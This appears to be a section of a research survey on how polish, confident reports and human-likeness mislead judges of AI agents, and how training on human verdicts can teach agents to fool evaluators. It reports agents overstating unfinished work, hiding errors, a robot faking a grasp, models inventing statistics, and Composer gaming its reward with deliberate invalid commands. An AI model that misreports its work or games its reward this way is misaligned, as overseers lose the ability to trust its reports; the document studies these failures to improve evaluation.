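In the UPS case, evidence was missing and the annotator filled the gap with general knowledge. The Porsche case looks more like a halo effect, with the annotator trusting the answer because the search had been methodical. The annotator had learned to be wary of "rewarding plausibility over verified completion". This is one person's recollection after reading a persuasive critique, so it is weak evidence of how common each cause is. Still, it suggests that a methodical process can mislead a judge as much as an attractive result can.

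*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies, each with twelve participants, who checked the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and displays its steps. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often defended it by saying that the agent had followed a "reasonable" process.

In the first study, participants supervised three tasks at once. Excluding runs that hit technical problems or ran out of time, the final result was wrong in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to collect recipes and ten of twelve attempts to compare the cost of aquarium tickets. One participant read in the agent's log that it had added three items to a food order and believed it, although the browser on screen showed only two.

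### Length, formatting and citations

Research on how polish affects judges began with written answers. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers to their own questions, longer answers tended to win more votes. In 2024 its operators began publishing rankings statistically adjusted for length and for formatting such as headings and lists, and some models changed rank. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to chatbots that search the web. People tended to prefer answers with more citations, even when the cited pages didn't support the claims.

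These findings come from patterns in votes, not from experiments that added citations to otherwise identical answers. A longer answer may be more complete, so adjusting for length can remove credit for completeness as well as for padding.

Findings about how judges rate written answers apply only partly to agents. A written answer is the whole product, whereas an agent's closing message reports on work done elsewhere, such as in a file or an online shop. If judges see only the message, polish may mislead them more than it would in a chat, because they can't check the message against the work. Polish should matter less if they can open the file.

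In the second study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants used one of three kinds of summary to decide whether an agent's answer was correct. They found errors most often with a specification of the task, less often with citations, and least often with a flowchart of the agent's process. This is compatible with *Search Arena*, because the study varied the kind of summary, not the number of citations. The flowchart's poor result fits the idea that a sensible-looking process encourages trust.

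### Confident reports of unfinished work

Agents often give judges a misleading account of what they did. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classifies 235 claims, 69.3% of those it studied, as overstating the success of the task. In one case, a web page needed dropdown menus. The agent changed one form, confirmed that the program would build, and reported that all the changes were in place, but other controls still used text boxes. The successful build made the report more convincing, though it didn't show that the menus had been added.

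Reviews of documents and code raise the same problem. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of the incomplete runs ended with a misleading report that either claimed a full review or did not mention the gap. Runs that overclaimed were also more likely to miss defects the researchers had planted in the files.

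Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, tested whether model judges believe an agent's false claims of success. The runs came from tau2-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which a program checks the final state. Of 1,730 failed runs, 616 ended with the agent claiming success. Advani scored five models on how likely each was to find a random false success more doubtful than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. No judge scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification.

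Advani attributes this mistake to confident language. Judges' completion scores were 0.27 to 0.36 points higher for runs that contained phrases such as "successfully processed", whatever the actual outcome. But tone can't be the whole explanation, because the judges still didn't exceed 0.65 in a version of the test that removed the agent's closing message or in one that removed everything the agent had said. They were also poor at recognising success from the remaining evidence.

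A simple word-count classifier trained on labelled runs scored 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. The text therefore contained useful clues, but knowing that runs of a certain kind often fail doesn't prove that a particular run failed.

Advani's second result, a best score of 0.54 on the AppWorld benchmark, is weaker evidence than it appears. All 200 runs in that test were failures, and the agent had claimed success in half of them and admitted failure in the rest. A perfect judge would say that all 200 had failed, and would score about 0.5 if it were equally sure of each.

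All of these judges were models. People may be more or less suspicious of a cheerful closing message than models are, but none of these studies tested people by changing the message while keeping the work the same.

### The report, the record and the final state

*trajectory-judge* (2026) offers a good way to measure what a judge misses by reading only the agent's answer. Two model judges audit the same customer-support run under nearly identical instructions. The first gets only the request and the final answer, while the second also gets every thought, tool call and result. The first judge is not allowed to report a fault just because it cannot check a step. Researchers could use the same design with two groups of human judges.

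Rosset and colleagues compared automatic judges. The WebVoyager judge reads the agent's final answer and the screenshots, while WebJudge reads the action log and selected screenshots but not the final answer. When both used GPT-5.2, WebVoyager passed 10% of the failed runs on one set and 28% on another, while WebJudge passed 7% and 26%, respectively. The comparison is rough because the two judges also differ in other ways, but it gives no reason to think that the agent's answer caused most of the false passes.

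Hiding the answer can also keep judges from noticing a failure. In the Brooklyn task, a judge who never saw the final message could not have known that the agent had found the list but failed to pass it on.

A run with a bad record can also produce an acceptable report. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), agents did data analyses in which they sometimes had to refrain from a calculation that the data did not support. Experts who did not know which agent they were auditing read reports from 32 runs that had failed this test. Seventeen reports asserted a conclusion that the task ruled out or recommended a disqualified action. The other 15 left out the invalid figure or used an alternative that the experts accepted. A client who cared only about the report might have reason to accept those 15, even though someone judging the process would fail all 32 runs.

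The final state can be equally incomplete evidence of what an agent did. Advani cites Cao and colleagues, who found procedural violations in 27% to 78% of the runs that a customer-service benchmark had counted as successes. If an agent issues the right refund but skips a required check, the database still looks correct. A judge needs the final state to assess the outcome, the record of the agent's actions to assess the process, and the agent's report to know what it told the user.

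### Human-likeness as a cue

In the Navigation Turing Test (Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues, 2021), people watched pairs of videos of players navigating a video game and decided which player was more likely to be human. Human-likeness was the right thing to measure because the researchers wanted agents that move like people. In most evaluations of agents, it is only indirect evidence that an agent completed the task. Judges may rely on it because people usually succeed at these tasks, but an agent can move naturally without completing the task.

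The BASALT results suggest that judges can distinguish a good appearance from a completed task when they answer separate questions about each. According to Milani and colleagues, GoUp did poorly on human-likeness, yet judges still credited it with waterfalls at close to the human rate. If the halo effect had been overwhelming, GoUp's awkward play should have led judges to credit it with fewer waterfalls.

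A waterfall is hard to miss, though, and a good appearance may sway judges' overall verdicts more than their factual answers. Researchers could check this in the BASALT data by taking the comparisons in which a judge found one player more human-like but said only the other had made a waterfall, and counting how often each player won overall.

### Making the agent show its work

A task description can help judges get the evidence they need by requiring the agent to show its result. The BASALT house task, which Milani and colleagues reprint, tells the agent to finish with a brief tour, turning slowly so that all the walls and the roof are visible. Without the tour, an agent that had finished only one wall could end the video facing it. The animal pen task has no such requirement, so the gate or one of the two animals may never come into view.

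The same idea would work on a computer. If the task description required the agent to open the compressed image's properties at the end, a screenshot would show the file size.

Requiring the agent to display its work reveals only what the author of the description thought to ask for. A tour of the house, for example, doesn't show that the agent trampled a farm behind it. The requirement also gives the agent another way to fail, so organisers should decide in advance how judges should treat an agent that builds a good house but gives no tour. The organisers did not compare videos with and without the tour, so its benefit is plausible but unmeasured.

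### Letting judges inspect the state

Judges depend less on what the agent shows them if they can inspect its work themselves. The students who labelled agents' phone runs for Wang, Gu and colleagues saw screenshots from before and after each step alongside the video. *AJ-Bench* (2026) lets a model judge explore a live environment after the run has taken place there, and instructs it not to rely on the text of the run alone.

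*NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes an AI evaluator that starts with the saved record and can open the agent's original workspace when the record leaves the outcome unclear. For each requirement, it must report its evidence, its uncertainty and the checks it made. This would also be a good rule for human judges, because a judge who leaves the evidence blank may be guessing.

Some indirect evidence suggests that independent access to the state helps. In the telephone-support part of tau2-bench, a simulated user could check whether the agent's actions had worked, and only 3% of failures were false successes. In the airline and retail parts, where the user had no such access, the figures were 45% and 47%. Advani cautions that one such domain isn't enough to establish the cause.

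### Asking about facts before the verdict

A form can also put questions about specific problems before the question of whether the task succeeded. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) uses this order for a model judge, which must consider side effects, repeated actions and efficiency before it gives a verdict on success. The idea is that a judge who has already looked for faults is less likely to approve the run too easily. The stricter prompt in *CUARewardBench* worked in a similar way, but it also led to more good runs being rejected.

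The evidence from people is less encouraging. For their third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The twelve participants found errors faster, by about 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy improved by only 0.18 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from no change in a group that small. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the agent than before, by 0.85 standard deviations. A neat list of requirements may therefore create its own halo effect by making the work look already checked.

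The questions probably need to make judges check the evidence. "Which items are in the basket?" is better than "Did the agent add the right items?" because a judge can answer the second question from the log alone.

### Planting failures

Like DeepMind's reference episodes, runs that evaluators know have failed let them measure false passes directly. Evaluators can produce these runs easily by swapping instructions, as *AgentHorizon* does. For example, they can take a good run in which an agent booked a table for four and show it with a description that asks for a table for five. The agent did its original task well, so the run looks competent, but the judge should fail it because the table is for the wrong number of people. If judges pass 6 of 40 such runs, their false-pass rate on this kind of failure is probably between about 6% and 30%.

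Swapped instructions produce near misses rather than crashes, endless loops or gradual drift, so a judge's score on them won't apply to every failure. The planted failures should also include harmful side effects. On *AgentHorizon*, the main model judges identified this type of failure least often, even when they had the instruction. A judge who has found the requested file may not check what else the agent changed.

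### Giving judges enough time

Giving judges more time helps only if they use it to examine the work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) summarises two small studies of software developers. In one, four engineers paid less attention as a task went on and overlooked details of what their AI assistant had produced. In the other, seventeen developers described their oversight as spot checks and rules of thumb. BASALT's average of about six minutes for two house videos would have left little time for anything more.

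Evaluators can remove the reward for rushing by paying judges for their time instead of for completed forms. They can also suggest where judges should look first. The annotator who described the Porsche and Brooklyn cases said many mistakes occurred in the "last mile", after most of the work had gone well. A judge with ten minutes should probably check what the user received first, then go back through the run.

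### When looks are part of the task

These remedies could go too far. The waterfall description asks for something beautiful, and the house task requires matching the village's style. A judge who rewards an attractive house is following the description, and an evaluation that hid the house's appearance would be less valid. Presentation also matters when the description doesn't mention it. A client who orders a spreadsheet expects readable columns, and headings or citations can make a long report easier to use and check. Some of the preference for good presentation that chat rankings adjust for may therefore be reasonable.

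Appearance becomes a problem when judges let it make up for missing work. If the description asks for an animal pen with a gate and two cows, an ugly pen that has them should rank above a beautiful one without a gate. If both pens are complete, the judge can reasonably prefer the better-looking one. Judges can use a form to check for each required part first, then compare appearance only among runs that have them all. Evaluators should report the two results separately, so readers can see whether an agent won because it finished more tasks or because its finished work looked better.

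## Whether training agents on human verdicts makes appearances less trustworthy

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind tried to train a simulated robot to grasp objects. They showed people pairs of short videos and asked which came closer to the goal. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) gives this as an example of an agent that tricks its evaluators.

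Judges can mistake a good appearance for a completed task even when the agent hasn't trained on their verdicts. But training on those verdicts rewards the agent for each of these mistakes, so the agent may learn to cause more of them.

### Why the judges could not see the difference

A camera records the direction of an object but not its distance. Every point on a straight line from the lens lands on the same spot in the picture, so a hand around a ball and a hand floating in front of it can cover the same part of the image. The floating hand looks slightly larger, but even a careful judge who doesn't know exactly how large it should look would have to give both runs the same verdict.

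In most of the experiments in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), contractors read a description of one or two sentences and compared clips lasting one or two seconds, usually taking three to five seconds to answer. As in DeepMind's later feedback training, the agent learned from a reward model, which predicted people's judgements. If the judges can't tell a real grasp from a fake one, the reward model has no basis for scoring them differently, and the agent will learn whichever is easier. Floating was presumably easier, since a real grasp also requires the right distance and a grip.

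OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene so that judges could estimate depth, and reports that this solved the problem.

### How much harm selection does

An invented example shows when rewarding appearance makes the work worse. Suppose a judge's score for a run is the sum of its real quality and its appearance. The two are independent, and each follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A developer records 100 runs and keeps the one with the highest score.

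The scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a standard bell curve averages about 2.51, so the winning score averages 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.5. Quality and appearance vary equally, so each contributes an average of about 1.8 points, half the total.

The winner's score is mislading because half of it is appearance, but the winner is still much better than an average run. Judging by quality alone would have produced a winner with a quality of 2.5, so rewarding appearance lost some of the possible improvement without making anything worse.

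Selection can lower quality if the trade-off between quality and appearance is steep enough. Suppose that for each point of quality an agent gives up, it gains 1.5 points of appearance on average, perhaps because it spends its time on a persuasive report instead of the work. If the scores are as spread out as before, the winner's quality is about 0.9 points below average. If agents gained less than one point of appearance for each point of quality they gave up, selection would still improve the work.

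Rare tricks that greatly inflate appearance can also do harm. Suppose quality and appearance are again independent, but one run in 100 uses a trick that adds 10 points of appearance. The winner's quality averages about 1.0 if the developer picks the best of 10 runs, but about 0.8 if the developer picks the best of 100. It falls because 63% of batches of 100 contain at least one run that uses the trick, and such a run nearly always wins.

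| Best of 100 runs | Judged score | Real quality | Appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality and appearance independent | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Steep trade-off | 3.5 | −0.9 | 4.4 |
| Rare trick | 7.9 | 0.8 | 7.1 |

The trick in this example doesn't change the quality of the work. If a trick replaces the work, as the robot's did, the winning run can be worse than an average one.

Training resembles many rounds of selection, each starting from the previous round's winners. If quality and appearance are independent, both can keep rising. But a trick that occurs in one in 100 runs at the start may occur in nearly all runs by the end.

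### A theory of judges who see only part of the run

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem with a mathematical model of a judge who sees part of each run, forms a belief about the rest, and tends to prefer the run with the higher expected value under that belief. The usual training method assumes that the judge saw everything, so with unlimited comparisons it rewards the agent for the value the judge thinks it delivered.

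Lang and colleagues measure two kinds of error. Overestimation is the average amount by which judges overrate the agent's runs, counting zero for any run they don't overrate. Underestimation is the same for runs they underrate. They then define two failures by comparing the trained agent with a reference agent:

- *Deceptive inflation* means that overestimation is higher and the agent also looks better to the judge.
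- *Overjustification* means that underestimation is lower but the agent's true value is also lower.

They prove that training on such verdicts leads to at least one of these failures whenever the agent that looks best is not truly the best, provided that what the judge sees depends only on what happened. The proof relies on a simple identity:

average judged value − average true value = overestimation − underestimation

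Replacing the truly best agent with the one that looks best raises the judged value and lowers the true value, so the judged value minus the true value increases. This difference equals overestimation minus underestimation, so overestimation must rise or underestimation must fall.

Their examples involve an agent that installs software while a judge reads the log. The values here are invented to keep the arithmetic short. For deceptive inflation, suppose an installation works half the time. Success is worth 10 points, skipping the installation 0, a failure with a visible error message −5, and a failure with a hidden one −8. The hidden failure is worse because the user doesn't know that anything went wrong.

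An agent that leaves error messages visible averages 2.5 points, and the judge values it correctly. An agent that hides them averages only 1 point. But if the judge sees an empty log and thinks there is a 90% chance that the agent skipped the installation and a 10% chance that it hid a failure, the judge values the log at −0.8. The judge then estimates that the hiding agent averages 4.6 points, so training favours it. Training would stop favouring it only if the judge thought that at least 62.5% of empty logs concealed failures.

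As an example of overjustification, suppose the installation always works but normally leaves no message. A quiet success is worth 10 points to the user, and a success with an unwanted long log is worth 7. If the judge thinks an empty log means success with only 40% probability, and otherwise means the agent did nothing, which is worth 0, the judge values the quiet success at 4. Training then favours the long log, and the user loses 3 points because the judge was too suspicious.

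Lang and colleagues tested similar examples with simulated judges and found that the agent's behaviour changed almost exactly where the theory predicted. They did not test how suspicious real people are of an empty log. Their theorem also compares the trained agent with the best possible one, so an agent could inflate its results and still be far better than it was before training.

### Judges' errors before and after training

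*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how often people misjudged language models' work before and after training. The models answered questions or wrote programs in a single attempt, so they were not agents acting over many steps. But the tasks had known answers, so the researchers could count the judges' mistakes.

For the reading task, 35 judges saw a passage of about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), a question with two possible answers, and the model's answer with its argument for it. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. For the programming task, 10 students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests on it. Judges did not know whether an output came from the model before or after training. They earned more for correct verdicts.

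These judges did not supply the training verdicts. The reading models learned from two reward models trained on other people's judgments, one on judgments of answers to similar questions and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For programming, code earned a reward if it passed the problem's two easiest tests. Wen and colleagues chose this stand-in because their judges usually wrote two or three simple tests. It matched the judges' verdicts almost as well as the judges matched one another.

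Training barely changed how often the models were correct, but judges approved their work more often.

| | Reading, general preferences | Reading, task-specific judgments | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Judges' error rate | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that judges approved | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

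An error rate of 58.5% is worse than random guessing. The last row uses only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the rise.

The judges don't seem to have become careless. On the reading task, they used the full three minutes before and after the model was trained. On the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for 90% of the programming judges and more than 70% of the reading judges, so a few gullible people don't explain the overall increase.

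After training, the reading model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and its arguments were less often self-contradictory. Programs written after training were harder to read and tended to pass the judges' tests. One program passed all four tests a judge had written but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for true correctness instead of the stand-ins for human judgment. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled judges far less often. This suggests that the increase in misleading outputs came mainly from rewarding the stand-ins, not from training itself.

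### The missing story

The most serious criticism of this study is that its reward models for the reading task never received the story. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) report this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, after examining the code. The reward models scored the model's argument from only the question, the two answers and the argument itself, so they could reward a plausible argument but could not check whether it was true.

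The model in training had the same problem, because the software cut off most of each story. Chandna and colleagues estimate that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The software also shortened about a third of the programming problems and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code.

They repeated the training with general preferences, this time giving both models the full story, using a newer language model and letting it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. When they removed most of the story again and kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy did not fall as the reward rose. Missing evidence therefore explains most of the shortfall in learning but may not fully explain why the original model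 became misleading.

Wen and colleagues told their critics that they had limited the information intentionally, because people in a hurry can't check long documents either. That is a reasonable experiment, but the original paper doesn't mention the restriction and describes the training as standard practice. The criticism makes it hard to accept the study as evidence of what ordinary training does.

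It weakens the study less as a measurement of judges. The judges could read the passage and still approved far more wrong answers after the model had trained against a reward model that was not given the passage. The same could happen if an agent learns from judges who read only its closing report and is then evaluated by judges who can open the files but have little time. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human part of the study, so it is unknown whether their more accurate model's remaining mistakes would also have fooled people more often. They also studied only one of the three training setups.

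### Agents trained on users' reactions

More recently, the software company Cursor has been training its coding agent, Composer, partly on how real users respond to it. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues say this method lets the company release a new version every five hours. In trials against the previous version, users kept the agent's edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

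The team also caught Composer exploiting the reward in two ways. The training software discarded any example in which the agent issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue one deliberately when it was likely to fail the task. The team then started counting invalid commands as failures. Composer also learned to ask the user a question instead of making a risky edit, because it could not lose points for code it had not written. The team noticed this from a fall in the number of edits and changed the reward to stop it.

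In both cases, the agent exploited the way Cursor turned reactions into rewards, but neither case shows that users mistook bad work for good. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to cheat than a simulated test because they are trying to get something done. This is probably true of mistakes that users notice within the hour or so it takes to collect their reactions. But if nobody finds a bug for a month, no complaint would arrive in time, and the faulty code would count as a kept edit. The reported gains measure approval, so they can't show whether the code became more correct.

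Some researchers suspect that training is one reason agents claim to have finished work they haven't done. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* cites earlier arguments that reinforcement learning makes models more sensitive to what graders seem to reward. But it did not test the same models before and after training on human verdicts, so its results can't show that such training caused the false claims.

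The judges may also change during training. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes a possible feedback loop in which tired supervisors approve any plan that reads fluently, and training on their approval produces agents that are even harder to supervise well. The loop is a plausible hypothesis, not an experimental result.

### Why developers still train on human verdicts

Training on human verdicts can greatly improve what agents actually do. Christiano and colleagues tested their method on simulated robot tasks that had a programmed reward, which they hid from the agents and used only to measure performance. With 700 human comparisons, the agents did nearly as well as agents trained directly on that reward. In the corrected reading experiment, which also measured success against known answers, a reward model based on human preferences produced a gain of 23 points. DeepMind's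 feedback-trained agents improved too, although human judges scored them.

In the selection example, quality rose because judges could partly see it. The same is probably true of most agent tasks. A coding agent that writes working programs will usually please its users more than one that only pretends to, and doing the work may be easier to learn than faking it convincingly. The danger is greatest when a task is very hard to do but easy to fake, as with the robot hand.

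Developers can also reduce the danger by giving judges more evidence, as the white lines did for the robot and the full story did for the reading task. Access to the finished files could do the same for work on a computer.

Christiano and colleagues kept collecting human comparisons throughout training, which stopped the agent from exploiting flaws in the reward model. If the reward model scores some odd behaviour too highly, people will soon see clips of it and mark it down. But this corrects only mistakes that people can recognise, so new judges watching the robot hand from the same angle would have approved it again.

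Replacing the judges has the same limit. New judges don't have the personal habits of the people who supplied the training verdicts, but they may have the same general weaknesses. Invented statistics still persuaded the reading judges in Wen and colleagues' study, who had not supplied any of the training verdicts.

Another option is to correct the reward for the judges' known error rates. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) takes this approach with model judges, warning that treating their verdicts as the truth can bias learning. If judges pass a fixed share of failed runs at random, a developer can estimate that share and correct for it. But if the agent learns which failures the judges pass, the share will rise and the correction will be out of date.

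*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that an agent may learn to predict the evaluator's verdict instead of the truth, even if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training. Both strategies earn the same reward in training, but they produce different behaviour on later tasks where the evaluator is wrong. Giving evaluators better evidence during training therefore can't guarantee that their approval will remain trustworthy on harder tasks.

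### How to tell when approval and correctness are parting

Held-out checks, which measure success but play no part in training, can show whether training on human verdicts has made appearances less trustworthy. Examples are executable checks and expert reviews with full access to the agent's work. A developer can apply them to a random sample of runs from before and after training and compare the results with the usual human verdicts.

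A rise in approval alone doesn't show what changed. In this invented example, approval rises from 46% to 56% in three different ways.

| | Runs that succeed | Failed runs that judges pass | Successful runs that judges fail | Approval | Approved runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 30% | 30% | 46% | 61% |
| The work improves | 65% | 30% | 30% | 56% | 81% |
| Failures become more convincing | 40% | 47% | 30% | 56% | 50% |
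| Successes become easier to recognise | 40% | 30% | 5% | 56% | 68% |

In the last two rows, approval rises while correctness stays the same, but only one of these changes is harmful. An agent that explains its work better may help judges recognise successes they used to miss. The clearest warning sign is that judges pass a larger share of failed runs.

That share can also rise because the agent has improved. It stops making obvious mistakes, so its remaining failures may be subtler and harder to catch. Developers can allow for this by comparing only tasks that the agent failed both before and after training, as Wen and colleagues did. They should also have the same blinded judges assess a mix of old and new runs, in case the judges' standards have shifted.

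The sample has to include new failures from the trained agent, because old reference runs with known answers can't contain a trick that the agent learned later. The old runs can still show whether judges have become more lenient.

The sample of failed runs also has to be fairly large. If judges pass 30% of 200 failed runs from before training and 40% of 200 from after it, the difference is 10 points, with a margin of error of about 9. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time would need 1,000 runs to produce 200 failures. Smaller samples could still reveal a change as large as the 18 to 24 points in Wen and colleagues' study.

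Developers also have to keep the checks out of training. If they repeatedly choose the version that does best on the same held-out check, they may eventually favour an agent that exploits the check's gaps. Cursor runs each new version of Composer through separate tests before release, which should catch large regressions, but a team that does this every five hours needs to replace some of its tests from time to time.

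A held-out check is hardest to find for the tasks that most need human judges. When the task is a matter of taste, such as making a beautiful waterfall in Minecraft, the developer can only test whether people who look more closely also approve. To do this, the developer can ask new judges to watch the whole run without a time limit. If they like the trained agent's waterfalls much less than the original judges did, the agent has probably learned to make a good first impression.
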